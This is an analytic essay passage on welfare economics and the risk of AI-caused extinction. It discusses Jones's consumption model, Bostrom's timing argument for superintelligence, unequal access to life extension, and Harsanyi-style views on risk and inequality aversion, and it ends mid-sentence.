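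A large part of humanity lives below the line. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used World Bank figures for 189 countries in 2015. In 77 of them, including India and Pakistan, average national income was below $4,036 per person at market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries would lift some people over the line, but by no means all. Jones put US living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed nations. A person with a fiftieth of average US consumption would score −43. Jones added that most people throughout history lived in conditions not much worse than those, so the formula would also rate most past lives as worse than death. A planner who relied on these scores would regard the extinction of a very poor population as an improvement.

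The formula gives doubtful answers even well above $5,700. In a note to his graph of v(c), Jones mentioned the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should arguably be worth at least one year's consumption, because a person who dies loses that consumption anyway. With γ = 2, v(c) falls below 1 at about $11,400 a year, and the poorer person in the example, on $8,000, is already below that.

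Steeper curvature raises the line. With γ = 3 the line is about $11,100, so the person on $8,000 would score below death and the example would not work. Under logarithmic utility the line is about $100 a year, which hardly anyone could survive on. Jones's newer figure for US consumption, $56,000, raises the γ = 2 line to about $10,200. It also raises the cutoff for a person who starts at 0.2 from 69 to 90 percent, a much bigger change than for a person who starts at 1.

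These results arise because a single constant, ū, has to fit both the value of life in rich countries and the income at which life becomes worth living. Jones set it to match the value of life of an average American, but with γ = 2, utility then falls so steeply at lower incomes that poor people's lives come out as not worth living. Growiec and Prettner set it to match subsistence instead, which made the value of life in rich countries too high. With logarithmic utility, one value of ū can be roughly right for both rich and poor.

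The constant also reverses the effect of risk aversion at low incomes. Jones expected very risk-averse people to refuse the gamble, and in his formula they do if they have average consumption. But for the person on $8,000, the cutoff is 69 percent with γ = 2 and 34 percent with the less risk-averse logarithmic utility. All the curves give the same value of life at the US average, so at incomes below it the more risk-averse curves give life a lower value, and people have less to lose by gambling. This result comes from the calibration and isn't evidence of how cautiously poor people behave.

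### How the value of life changes with income

Economists can check the slope of the curve against what people pay for safety. The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1 percent. In Jones's formula, if consumption moves in step with income, it works out as

elasticity = γ + 1/v(c)

At average US consumption, where v(c) is 6, the elasticity is 2.2 with γ = 2 and 1.2 with logarithmic utility. An elasticity above 1 means the value of life grows faster than income, so poorer people would accept more risk than richer people for the same percentage gain. At exactly 1, they would accept the same risk, and below 1 the rich would accept more, reversing Jones's prediction.

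Viscusi and Masterman estimated the elasticity from wages. Workers usually earn more in jobs where they are more likely to be killed, and the extra pay implies a value of a statistical life. Viscusi and Masterman collected 953 such estimates from 68 studies, 763 of them from the United States and the rest from 13 other countries. They corrected for publication bias, which arises because researchers are less likely to report estimates that look implausibly low. They found an elasticity of about 0.5 in the United States (0.7 without the correction) and about 1.1 elsewhere.

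The table shows the highest risk of death that each of the two people in the example would accept for a permanent 1 percent rise in consumption, under different elasticities. In every case, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to someone on $40,000.

| How the value of life varies | Person on $8,000 | Person on $72,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's formula, γ = 2 | 2.4% | 0.09% |
| Jones's formula, logarithmic utility | 0.23% | 0.15% |
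| Elasticity of 1 | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.22% |

With γ = 2, the poorer person would accept nearly 30 times as much risk as the richer one, but with the elasticity measured in the United States, the poorer person would accept about a third as much as the richer one. If the elasticity were 1 at every income, unequal starting points would make no difference, and the poor person, the rich person, the planner and the average person would each accept a 32 percent risk for a tenfold rise in consumption.

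Some evidence suggests that the elasticity is higher among the poor. When Viscusi and Masterman estimated it separately for low and high values of a statistical life, it was 2.58 at the 5th percentile and 0.35 at the 95th. But they called this only indirect support for the idea that the elasticity is higher at lower incomes, and India and Pakistan were the only two countries in their data that were not rich. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys that ask people directly what they would pay for safety, and found an elasticity of about 0.55 for more affluent countries and 1.0 for poorer ones. This also suggests a higher elasticity in poor countries, though one far below 2.58.

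Applying an elasticity of 2 to whole countries gives strange results. Starting from a US value of $9.6 million, Viscusi and Masterman calculated that a statistical life in the average low-income country would be worth about $1,000. With an elasticity of 1, which they preferred, it would be worth $107,000.

All this counts against γ = 2 as a description of how poor and rich people differ. By the formula above, an elasticity of 1.1 implies a γ of about 0.9, and an elasticity of 0.5 implies about a third. Jones rejected values that low because of the extreme risks they would justify. Comparisons over time fit his preference better. Viscusi and Masterman cite work by the economists Costa and Kahn, who followed changes in workers' incomes and found elasticities of 1.5 to 1.7, which would put γ at roughly 1.3 to 1.5. This is a problem for the whole family of models, because a single γ cannot fit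 both kinds of comparison. Comparisons between people at one time are the better guide to who would accept the gamble today, but comparisons over time are arguably the better guide to a future in which AI raises everyone's income.

### Whether a life should be valued by income

What people pay for safety depends on what they can afford. Someone who earns $8,000 a year cannot spend $10,000 on a safer car, however much they want to live. With an income elasticity of 1, Viscusi and Masterman's estimates of the value of a statistical life run from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. An analyst who added up dollars across the world would therefore count one death in Bermuda as heavily as about 400 in Burundi.

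Using a lower value of life in poorer countries can be defended when a safety rule raises prices for the people it protects. A rule based on a much richer country's value would make them buy more safety than they want, at the expense of food or school fees. Viscusi and Masterman proposed their values for countries making this kind of decision for their own populations. The defence is much weaker when one group bears the danger and another collects the benefit, because the low value then reflects only the victims' lack of money.

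Within a country, governments generally avoid the question by using one value of a statistical life for everybody. Around 2016 the US Department of Transportation used $9.4 million, the Department of Health and Human Services $9.6 million and the Environmental Protection Agency $9.7 million. Across countries, the official values do not follow income closely. Britain's transport department used $2.3 million in 2015, when a value based on British incomes would have been $7.4 million. Australia used $2.7 million, while Viscusi and Masterman calculated $10.3 million.

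A planner who adds up well-being instead of dollars still values lives by income. In the example with γ = 2, the death of a person who consumes 0.2 removes 2 points of well-being a year, while the death of a person who consumes 1.8 removes 6.4. The planner's tolerance for risk comes partly from counting a poor person's death as a smaller loss.

To separate that part from the rest, suppose the planner treats losing one's present life as equally bad for everyone, at 6 points a year, and counts the gains from AI as before. The average gain is then 2.5 points against a loss of 6, so the cutoff is 2.5/8.5, or 29 percent. A planner who refuses to rank lives by income would therefore accept less risk than the original 37 percent, but still more than twice the 13 percent that suits the average person. Most of the increase from 13 to 37 percent comes from how much extra consumption helps the poor,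 which does not depend on valuing their lives less.

### Risk tolerance and attitudes to AI

Studies have found that people in poorer countries tolerate more risk than people in richer ones, but that within a country the better-off tolerate more than the poor. In the experiments reported in *Risk attitudes, development, and growth* (Vieider, Chmura and Martinsson), 3,025 people in 30 countries chose between gambles for real money, and those in poorer countries were markedly more willing to take risks. Vieider, Beyene and colleagues (2018) found that 500 heads of households in the highlands of Ethiopia were more risk tolerant than students in most Western countries, but that the better-off among them were more tolerant than the poor. *Growth, Entrepreneurship, and Risk-Tolerance* (Bouchouicha and Vieider, 2019) reported both patterns in surveys of representative samples from 78 countries and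 called the combination a risk-income paradox.

Only the comparison between countries, not the one within countries, is consistent with Jones's argument. Neither tests it properly, because nobody in these experiments risked death. In his formula, rich and poor people with the same γ would make the same choice about a gamble that might, for example, double or halve their consumption. They would differ only when weighing consumption against staying alive. The experiments suggest that γ itself may vary with income and nationality, which makes a single value for everyone harder to defend.

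Surveys about AI come closer to the subject, but they also measure something different. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on them personally over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

| Family income | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
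| Lower | 17% | 23% | 32% | 27% |
| Middle | 22% | 28% | 32% | 16% |
| Upper | 34% | 31% | 24% | 11% |

Lower-income Americans were half as likely as upper-income Americans to expect a benefit from AI. They were also less likely to expect it to have a positive effect on society (14 percent, compared with 23 percent of upper-income Americans). This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if the poor were the most willing to accept risk.

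But the risk people will accept depends on what they could gain, and lower-income Americans may be right to expect less from AI. They are also less likely to use chatbots (41 percent do, compared with 66 percent of upper-income Americans).

How far pessimism could explain the pattern depends on the curvature of utility. With γ = 2, a person who starts at 0.2 would accept a 10 percent risk even if they saw only a one-in-twenty chance that AI would make them ten times richer and expected no gain otherwise. A person who starts at 1.8 and is certain of the tenfold gain would accept only 7 percent. The poorer person would accept less risk than the richer one only if they were nearly certain of missing out or expected a loss. Under logarithmic utility, the poorer person would have to think the gain about two-thirds likely to accept as much risk as the richer one, so ordinary doubts about who will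 benefit are enough to reverse the prediction.

Comparisons between countries partly suggest the opposite. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys from more than 30 countries and describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI, and North America and Europe as more sceptical. That roughly fits the idea that people in poorer countries see more to gain. But a country's income does not reliably predict its attitude. In Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, a survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, though Brazil is much poorer than the other four. In South Korea, which is rich, only 16 percent were. National attitudes may also reflect politics, such as a government's wish to keep up with its rivals. In the Pew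 survey, less educated people tended to be more concerned, which resembles the American pattern by income.

Even a survey question about concern mixes different reasons for opposing AI. A person may think extinction is likely, expect little benefit, or refuse the gamble even on good terms. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured perceived benefits and perceived risks with separate sets of questions, since people can see plenty of both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found almost equal levels of excitement and nervousness, often in the same people.

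People also differ in how dangerous they think AI is. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. The voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted development to slow down. Voters could have wanted a slowdown even if they were as tolerant of risk as the experts, because they believed the risk was higher.

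People who believe in a danger do not always treat it as urgent. In a US poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of the 27 percent may be willing to live with the risk. Others may think it remote, believe that their vote cannot affect it, or have given an answer they don't quite believe.

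The American surveys do clearly show caution about the current pace of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. To learn whether poor or rich people would accept more risk, researchers would have to promise respondents a gain of a stated size and ask for the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return.

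## Longer lives for everyone or only for some

Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from becoming ten times richer, but could gain a lot from living twice as long. The calculations so far have assumed that AI raises consumption without changing ordinary death rates. Jones also considered the case where AI lowers them. He thought that an AI that could speed up growth to 10 percent a year would surely find ways to reduce mortality too, perhaps including cures for cancer and heart disease. If utility has a ceiling, longer lives justify far more risk than any amount of extra consumption.

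### Why extra years avoid the ceiling

The ordinary death rate in Jones's fuller model, 1 percent a year, gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He compared this with a case in which AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average. The cutoffs are:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
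|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, total welfare without AI was 325 out of a possible 350. Those figures use a 2 percent discount rate, half of which is the annual chance of dying. Halving mortality therefore lowers the rate to 1.5 percent and raises the maximum welfare to 467. With fast growth, total welfare is 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. If AI halved mortality but did not increase growth, the cutoff would still be about 26 percent.

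Jones explained that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person's chance of being alive at some future date depends on the sum of ordinary mortality risk and extinction risk. If AI removes half a percentage point of ordinary risk each year and adds half a point of extinction risk, society gets faster growth without changing anyone's chance of survival. This is also why curvature matters so much less in the third column than in the second. Curvature reduces the value of extra consumption, but not of an extra year at a good standard of living. In an interview with SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, Jones said the size of the jump was a surprise.

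Giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious when mortality stays the same, but less cautious when AI halves mortality, because most of the extra years of life lie far in the future. With halved mortality, infinite consumption and γ = 2, Jones's lower discount rate raises the cutoff from 30.4 to 91.2 percent.

Part of that increase comes from extra people, since Jones kept the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He offered a simpler example to show that the result does not depend on this continuing growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, a planner who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The population still doubles in this example, but it does not keep growing.

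### Forty years against 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, reached much higher figures by counting years of life directly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only people who are alive today and asked whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would lengthen their lives on average. He put their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. He then supposed that AI-designed medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

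(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. The calculation uses Jones's cutoff formula, with years of life in place of well-being. Bostrom compared the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

The cutoff stays high under much more modest assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the cutoff would be 33 percent. If life also became twice as good, it would be 67 percent. Doubling the quality of life is a strong assumption by Jones's standards, because with γ = 2 even infinite consumption makes a year of life only a sixth better for someone at the US average. It would take something that money cannot buy now, such as restored youth.

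So far the choice has been between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also let safety research reduce the danger by a fixed percentage each year, while people went on dying of ordinary causes. In his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07 percent), and r is the speed at which research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 percent. Another year of research would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year and miss their chance of a longer life. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and eight months if it starts at 20 percent.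 If it starts at 5 percent, there is no reason to wait.

The risk a person should accept depends heavily on age. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch at a risk of 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left would wait until the risk had fallen to 13 percent. Bostrom also expected safety research to advance fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore favoured reaching that point quickly and then pausing, typically for months or a few years.

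Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year, which Bostrom treated as a medium rate, lowers the cutoff from 97 to 44 percent. At that rate, a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 years today, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2. Even an endless life would be worth only 33 years, so discounting caps the value of longevity much as curvature caps the value of consumption.

Bostrom also allowed that people may value a tenth extra century less than a first. He used a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, based on studies in health economics. With 40 and 1,400 years and no discounting, this lowers the cutoff only from 97 to 93 percent. The curvature may well be too low for stakes of this kind. It implies that people would accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, but Bostrom himself wrote that few would accept a 50 percent risk, even for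 a modest bonus on top of the doubling.

### If only one person in ten gets the treatment

Bostrom recognised that people would disagree about timing, because the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch. Anyone who puts the worst-off first therefore also has a reason to hurry. But his calculations assume that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life, and he left aside the question of which countries or people would benefit most. A LessWrong commenter, smith sfu ca, objected to this assumption for several reasons, including elite capture of the technology, the exclusion of whole countries and slow diffusion.

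Suppose one person in ten gets the 1,400 years, while everyone else keeps the 40 years they already have and gains nothing else from AI. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the cutoff is 1 − 40/176, or 77 percent.

| Who gets the longer life | Average life expectancy | Planner's cutoff | Planner's cutoff, 3% discounting | Cutoff for people without access |
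|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,400 years | 97% | 44% | – |
| One in two | 720 years | 94% | 28% | 0 |
| One in ten | 176 years | 77% | 7.3% | 0 |
| One in a hundred | 53.6 years | 25% | 0.8% | 0 |

A planner who maximises average life expectancy would therefore accept a 77 percent chance of killing everyone so that a tenth of humanity could live for 1,400 years. At that level of risk, expected remaining life rises from 40 years to about 318 for the tenth with access and falls to about nine for everyone else. The average across the whole population stays at 40 years.

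When one person in ten received all the extra consumption, the cutoff for γ = 2 was only 1.6 percent. The difference comes from how much a single winner can gain. If a share a of the population benefits, and each winner's well-being rises by G times its present level, then

δ* = aG / (1 + aG)

For consumption with γ = 2, G cannot exceed one-sixth for someone who starts at the US average. If remaining life rises from 40 years to 1,400, G is 34, so one winner's gain is as large as the whole remaining lives of 34 other people. A small group of winners can therefore outweigh everyone else. Concentrated consumption gains make the planner cautious, which is closer to what the majority would want, but concentrated longevity gains can leave the planner willing to take a very large risk that nine people in ten have no reason to accept.

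Discounting at 3 percent reduces G to 0.8 and removes most of this effect. The cutoff when one person in ten gets the treatment is then 7.3 percent, about a sixth of the cutoff for equal access. Assuming that each additional life-year is worth less than the one before lowers the cutoff much less. With Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 and no discounting, the planner would still accept a 56 percent risk when one in ten gets the treatment. Access also matters much more for a modest extension than for a huge one. If the treatment adds only 20 years, the cutoff drops from 33 percent when everyone gets it to 4.8 percent when one in ten does.

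Jones's model, with its smaller extension of life and a discount rate, gives figures in the same range. If everyone gets 10 percent growth but only one person in ten gets the lower mortality, the planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of up to 8 percent. That limit rises to 19 percent if half get the lower mortality and 29 percent if everyone does. The people left out still gain from growth and would accept up to 4.9 percent. At a 5 percent risk with one in ten having access, the planner would therefore go ahead, while the other nine would narrowly refuse. At the lower discount rate, with infinite consumption for all and longer lives for one in ten, the planner would accept up to 52 percent and the people left out only 3.1 percent.

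Unequal access also lengthens the wait before launch, though only modestly without discounting. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's planner waits 9.4 years when everyone will have access. When only one person in ten will, the planner waits 11.5 years and launches at a risk of 15 percent. With 3 percent discounting, the wait is 11 years with access for all and 28 years with access for one in ten. People without access would never want to launch while any risk remained.

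The mathematician Olle Häggström made a related criticism in *Full speed ahead!*. He objected that Bostrom considered only people alive today, paid little attention to what they want and said nothing about consent. Häggström thought a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. If most people expected to be left out, that majority would be hard to win, however high average life expectancy became.

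### How medical advances have spread

The zero in the table's last column is right only if people without access never get it. History gives some reason to hope that they will, but it also shows how long the wait can be. HIV drugs are the best-documented case. Effective combinations arrived in 1996, and by the late 1990s they had brought deaths under control in high-income countries. Bradol and Szumilin recount in *AIDS* that nobody at that time had a plan for treating people in the places with the most infections.

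Price was one of the largest obstacles to HIV treatment. A 2001 article on the New Zealand news site Scoop put the cost of treatment in the United States at $10,000 to $15,000 a year. About 95 percent of infected people lived in developing countries, where annual output per person ranged from $140 to $6,190. Worldwide AIDS deaths kept rising until 2004, eight years after the drugs appeared, and reached 2.1 million that year.

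The price of antiretroviral drugs then fell from the original $10,000–$15,000 a year to about $140 between 2000 and 2005, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Dollar A Day*. By 2018, most of the standard combinations cost less than $100 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021) by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. UNAIDS credits activists and competition from makers of generic drugs, most of them in India, so prices did not fall simply because the technology got older.

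Access to HIV treatment then expanded, from 7.6 million people in 2010 to 32.1 million in 2025, and annual deaths fell to 570,000, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026). In eastern and southern Africa, the region with the most infections, 85 percent of people with HIV now receive treatment, compared with 80 percent in western and central Europe and North America.

Expanding HIV treatment took nearly 30 years, though, and is still unfinished. Coverage is only 56 percent in eastern Europe and central Asia and 53 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. UNAIDS (2026) reported that around 9 million people with HIV were not on treatment in 2025, and that almost half of the children with HIV had no access to it. Even when drugs are cheap, treatment requires clinics, tests and funding, and international funding for the HIV response fell by 18 percent in 2025, the largest drop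 in almost two decades.

Covid-19 vaccines spread much faster, but they also reached rich countries first. At the end of 2021, a year after the first mass vaccinations, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Many of the pandemic's most dangerous months had passed by the time supplies reached the poorest countries.

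Some new drugs may reach poorer countries with a shorter delay. In 2025 the US company Gilead launched lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, at a US list price of $28,218 a year. Within months, generic manufacturers agreed to sell it for about $40 a year in 120 mostly poorer countries from 2027. That deal relied on licences from Gilead and on organisations built over two decades of fighting HIV. No such organisations exist yet for treatments against ageing.

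Large gaps in lifespan also persist within rich countries. Using tax and death records from 1999 to 2014, Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016) found in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States* that the richest 1 percent of American men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 percent. For women the difference was 10.1 years. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by more than two years for the richest 5 percent and hardly at all for the poorest 5 percent. Medicine is probably only part of the reason, since differences in lifespan between areas among poor Americans followed habits such as smoking more closely than access to medical care. So cheap treatments alone would probably not give rich and poor the same gain in years.

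### What a delay in access would cost

Some philosophers have suggested banning life extension if not everyone can have it. An article for the World Economic Forum (2018) rejects this as "leveling-down", making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Nobody proposes banning organ transplants on the grounds that there are too few organs. The article adds that a ban might delay the treatment from becoming cheap enough for everyone, as television sets did. It recommends that society subsidise access in the meantime.

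This is a good argument about a treatment that already exists or that researchers can develop safely. It is weaker when developing the treatment could kill the people who will not receive it. A patient who misses out on a transplant has not risked death so that someone else could have one. In Bostrom's gamble, everyone without access bears that risk, so refusing to launch would protect them from it.

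The argument about falling prices still matters, because late access is worth far more than none. Suppose one person in ten gets the treatment at launch and everyone else gets it 20 years later. On Bostrom's assumptions, 39 percent of those who wait would die before it reached them. The waiting group's life expectancy at launch would still be about 865 years, and their cutoff would rise from zero to 95 percent. With 3 percent discounting, the cutoff would be 21 percent, about half the figure for people who get the treatment immediately.

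They would also have to believe that the treatment will come. If they saw only a one-in-twenty chance of getting it after 20 years, their cutoff would be 1.3 percent with discounting, but still 51 percent without it. A small chance of an enormous lifespan can dominate an average, so in the undiscounted model almost any hope of eventual access justifies a very large risk. Anyone who finds that hard to accept also has a reason to doubt the model's 97 percent, which comes from counting years in the same way.

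Delaying superintelligence also does harm, since people who could have benefited die in the meantime. The harm would be smaller if ordinary medical research, perhaps helped by less powerful AI, slowed ageing first. Bostrom gave the example of a breakthrough that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does today. He thought such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, because new treatments need long clinical trials and more time to reach most of the world.

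## Aversion to risk, aversion to inequality and priority for the worse off

So far, the curvature parameter γ has measured how fast extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. Economists also use γ to describe how much people dislike risk, and Atkinson's measure uses the same kind of parameter for how much a society dislikes inequality. These are three different things, and separating them can change the risk cutoff.

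### One number for three attitudes

Surveys of life satisfaction provide evidence about the value of consumption that doesn't involve risk. Schmidt and Juijn reviewed such surveys in *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (2021) and found that doubling a household's income is associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in life satisfaction, whether income goes from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $80,000 to $160,000. This matches logarithmic utility (γ = 1), although one study they cite found that extra income loses value somewhat faster.

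A person whose well-being, w, is the logarithm of consumption, c, may still dislike gambling with well-being, and so choose between gambles by maximising the expected value of −e^(−w) instead of w. Since w = log c, −e^(−w) equals −1/c, which is the utility function for γ = 2, apart from a constant. An economist observing these choices would record a γ of 2, even though part of it reflects caution about well-being rather than the falling value of extra money.

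A planner could also arrive at the same formula because of a dislike of inequality in well-being. If individuals have logarithmic utility and no further dislike of risk, such a planner can rank distributions by adding up −1/c across people. The table uses the earlier one-shot example, in which AI makes average consumption ten times higher.

| What the curvature describes | Cutoff if everyone gains | Cutoff if one in ten gains |
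|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility and nothing more | 27.7% | 7.0% |
| γ = 2 for every purpose | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Logarithmic utility, plus aversion to inequality only | 27.7% | 1.7% |

For the last row, the planner replaces the unequal outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, 1.11, and then applies logarithmic utility. When everyone gains equally, inequality aversion has no effect and the planner accepts a risk of up to 27.7 percent. Concentrating the gains divides this cutoff by 16, compared with eight when γ is 2 for every purpose. A modeller who uses one parameter for every purpose may therefore be too cautious about shared gains and understate how much their distribution matters.

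### Harsanyi's argument for joining them

The economist John Harsanyi thought that aversion to risk and aversion to inequality should be the same thing. He sketched the argument in a short paper, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), and developed it in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set it out step by step. If a poor person recommends a distribution that favours the poor, nobody can tell whether the advice is impartial. Now suppose that the person does not know which position in society will be theirs. They have no way to favour themselves, so their choice is impartial in practice. Knowing nothing about their position, they give each one an equal chance. If they also maximise expected utility, they will rank societies by the average utility of their n members:

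W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Aversion to inequality is then the same as aversion to the risk of ending up in a bad position. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes a passage showing that Harsanyi thought the equal weights followed from rationality, without any further ethical assumption. His imaginary observer therefore reaches the same risk cutoff as the planner in the earlier examples.

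In his 1955 paper, Harsanyi reached a similar formula without the imaginary observer. He assumed that society, like each individual, maximises expected utility when it faces risk, and that society prefers whatever everyone prefers (the Pareto principle). He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, so society can have no separate concern for how utility is distributed.

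The philosopher John Rawls denied that ignorance justifies assigning every position an equal probability, or any probability. He recommended choosing the society whose worst position is best. Someone who applied that rule to every possible result of AI would refuse any risk of extinction, whatever the gains. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities inferred from gambles may not measure well-being. Doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change their choices, but it doubles their weight in Harsanyi's sum.

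The economist Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out that impartial observers differ in how much risk they will accept, and that the argument does not determine whose attitude is correct. If one person in ten gains, an observer with logarithmic utility would accept a 7.0 percent risk, while one with γ = 2 would accept only 1.6 percent.

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato regard this as a deeper problem than the one Sen raised, because neither of Harsanyi's results extends well to cases where people assign different probabilities. AI is such a case, since even experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction.

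### Diamond's coin

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, challenged the assumption that society should maximise expected utility. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally deserving, and a prize would raise either one's well-being from 0 to 4. A planner can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Harsanyi's sum is 4 in both cases, so it gives the planner no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

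One reply is to count the fair chance as part of Ben's well-being. Losing a fair draw is then better for him than never having been considered, and Harsanyi's sum is higher with the coin. Another reply is that Diamond's view seems to require endless tossing, because once the coin has come down for Ann, Ben no longer has a chance and the reason for tossing applies again. Defenders answer that the fairness of a decision can depend on the past, and that Ben has already had his chance.

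Diamond's objection implies that a gamble on AI would be fairer if everybody had an equal chance of being the one in ten who gains than if the winners were already known. Harsanyi's planner would accept the same risk in both cases.

### How people choose for themselves and for others

If Harsanyi is right, people who do not know their own position should dislike inequality exactly as much as they dislike personal risk. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues tested this in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025). They recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom online, to reflect the population by age, sex and party support, and analysed 297 of the responses.

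Participants read descriptions of five lives and rated each from 0 to 10 for life satisfaction. The person in the best life had a well-paid job they loved, a close family and excellent fitness, while the person in the worst was disabled, lonely and had trouble paying bills. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants then chose between a certain life and a gamble that could lead to a better or a worse one. In the personal version, they chose a medical treatment for themselves. In the social version, they chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that left some people better off and others worse off, knowing that the policy would affect them but not how. The chance of the worse result started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble.

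In most of the gambles between living states, the median participant refused a 1-in-2 chance of a worse life for themselves but accepted a 1-in-5 chance. For society, the median participant refused 1 in 5 and accepted 1 in 10. The gap between personal and social choices was wider when the worse result was death and the better one was a move from the worst life to the second worst. The median participant accepted a 1-in-5 chance of their own death, but refused a policy that would kill one person in ten and accepted one that would kill one in a hundred. Individual answers varied greatly around these medians.

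Excluding gambles involving death, 79 percent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 percent were averse to inequality. Cooper and colleagues report that 73 percent were more averse to inequality than to their own risk, but the heading in their results table suggests that this figure includes participants who were equally averse to both. The two attitudes were correlated (r = 0.62), and neither was related to political views.

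The difference is large enough to matter when assessing a whole country. Mean life satisfaction in the United Kingdom was 7.45. Judged by participants' average attitudes to personal risk, the actual distribution was as good as everybody having 6.99. Judged by their attitudes to inequality, it was only as good as everybody having 6.53.

These results are evidence against using one parameter for both attitudes, but they do not prove that people dislike inequality as such. Participants may have been more careful with other people's lives than with their own, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. The choices were also hypothetical. People tend to overestimate tiny probabilities, but correcting for that shrank the effects without reversing them. In the social gambles, a known share of the population would lose, so participants did not have to consider a chance that everyone would die together.

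### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. It is easy to confuse with the diminishing value of money, and Bostrom uses the example of a $100 bill to distinguish them. The money would normally help a poor person more than a rich one. But suppose the rich person has run out of cash, needs a taxi home and would benefit as much as the poor person. Someone who only adds up well-being wouldn't care who gets the bill, while a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person.

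To apply this to AI, the planner can add up the square roots of people's well-being instead of well-being itself. The square root is one of many possible formulas, and it gives fairly mild priority to the worse off. In the earlier example with a poor half and a rich half, γ was 2, and a year of life scored 2 for a person on $8,000 and 6.44 for a person on $72,000. With square roots, a small gain in well-being counts about 1.8 times as much for the poorer person as for the richer one.

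The planner must also decide whether to judge people's prospects or their final outcomes. Economists call these the ex ante and ex post approaches. Judging prospects means working out each person's expected well-being and then taking the square root. Judging final outcomes means taking the square root of well-being in each possible outcome and then averaging over the probabilities. If u is a person's well-being after a success and δ is the risk of extinction, which scores zero, the gamble is worth

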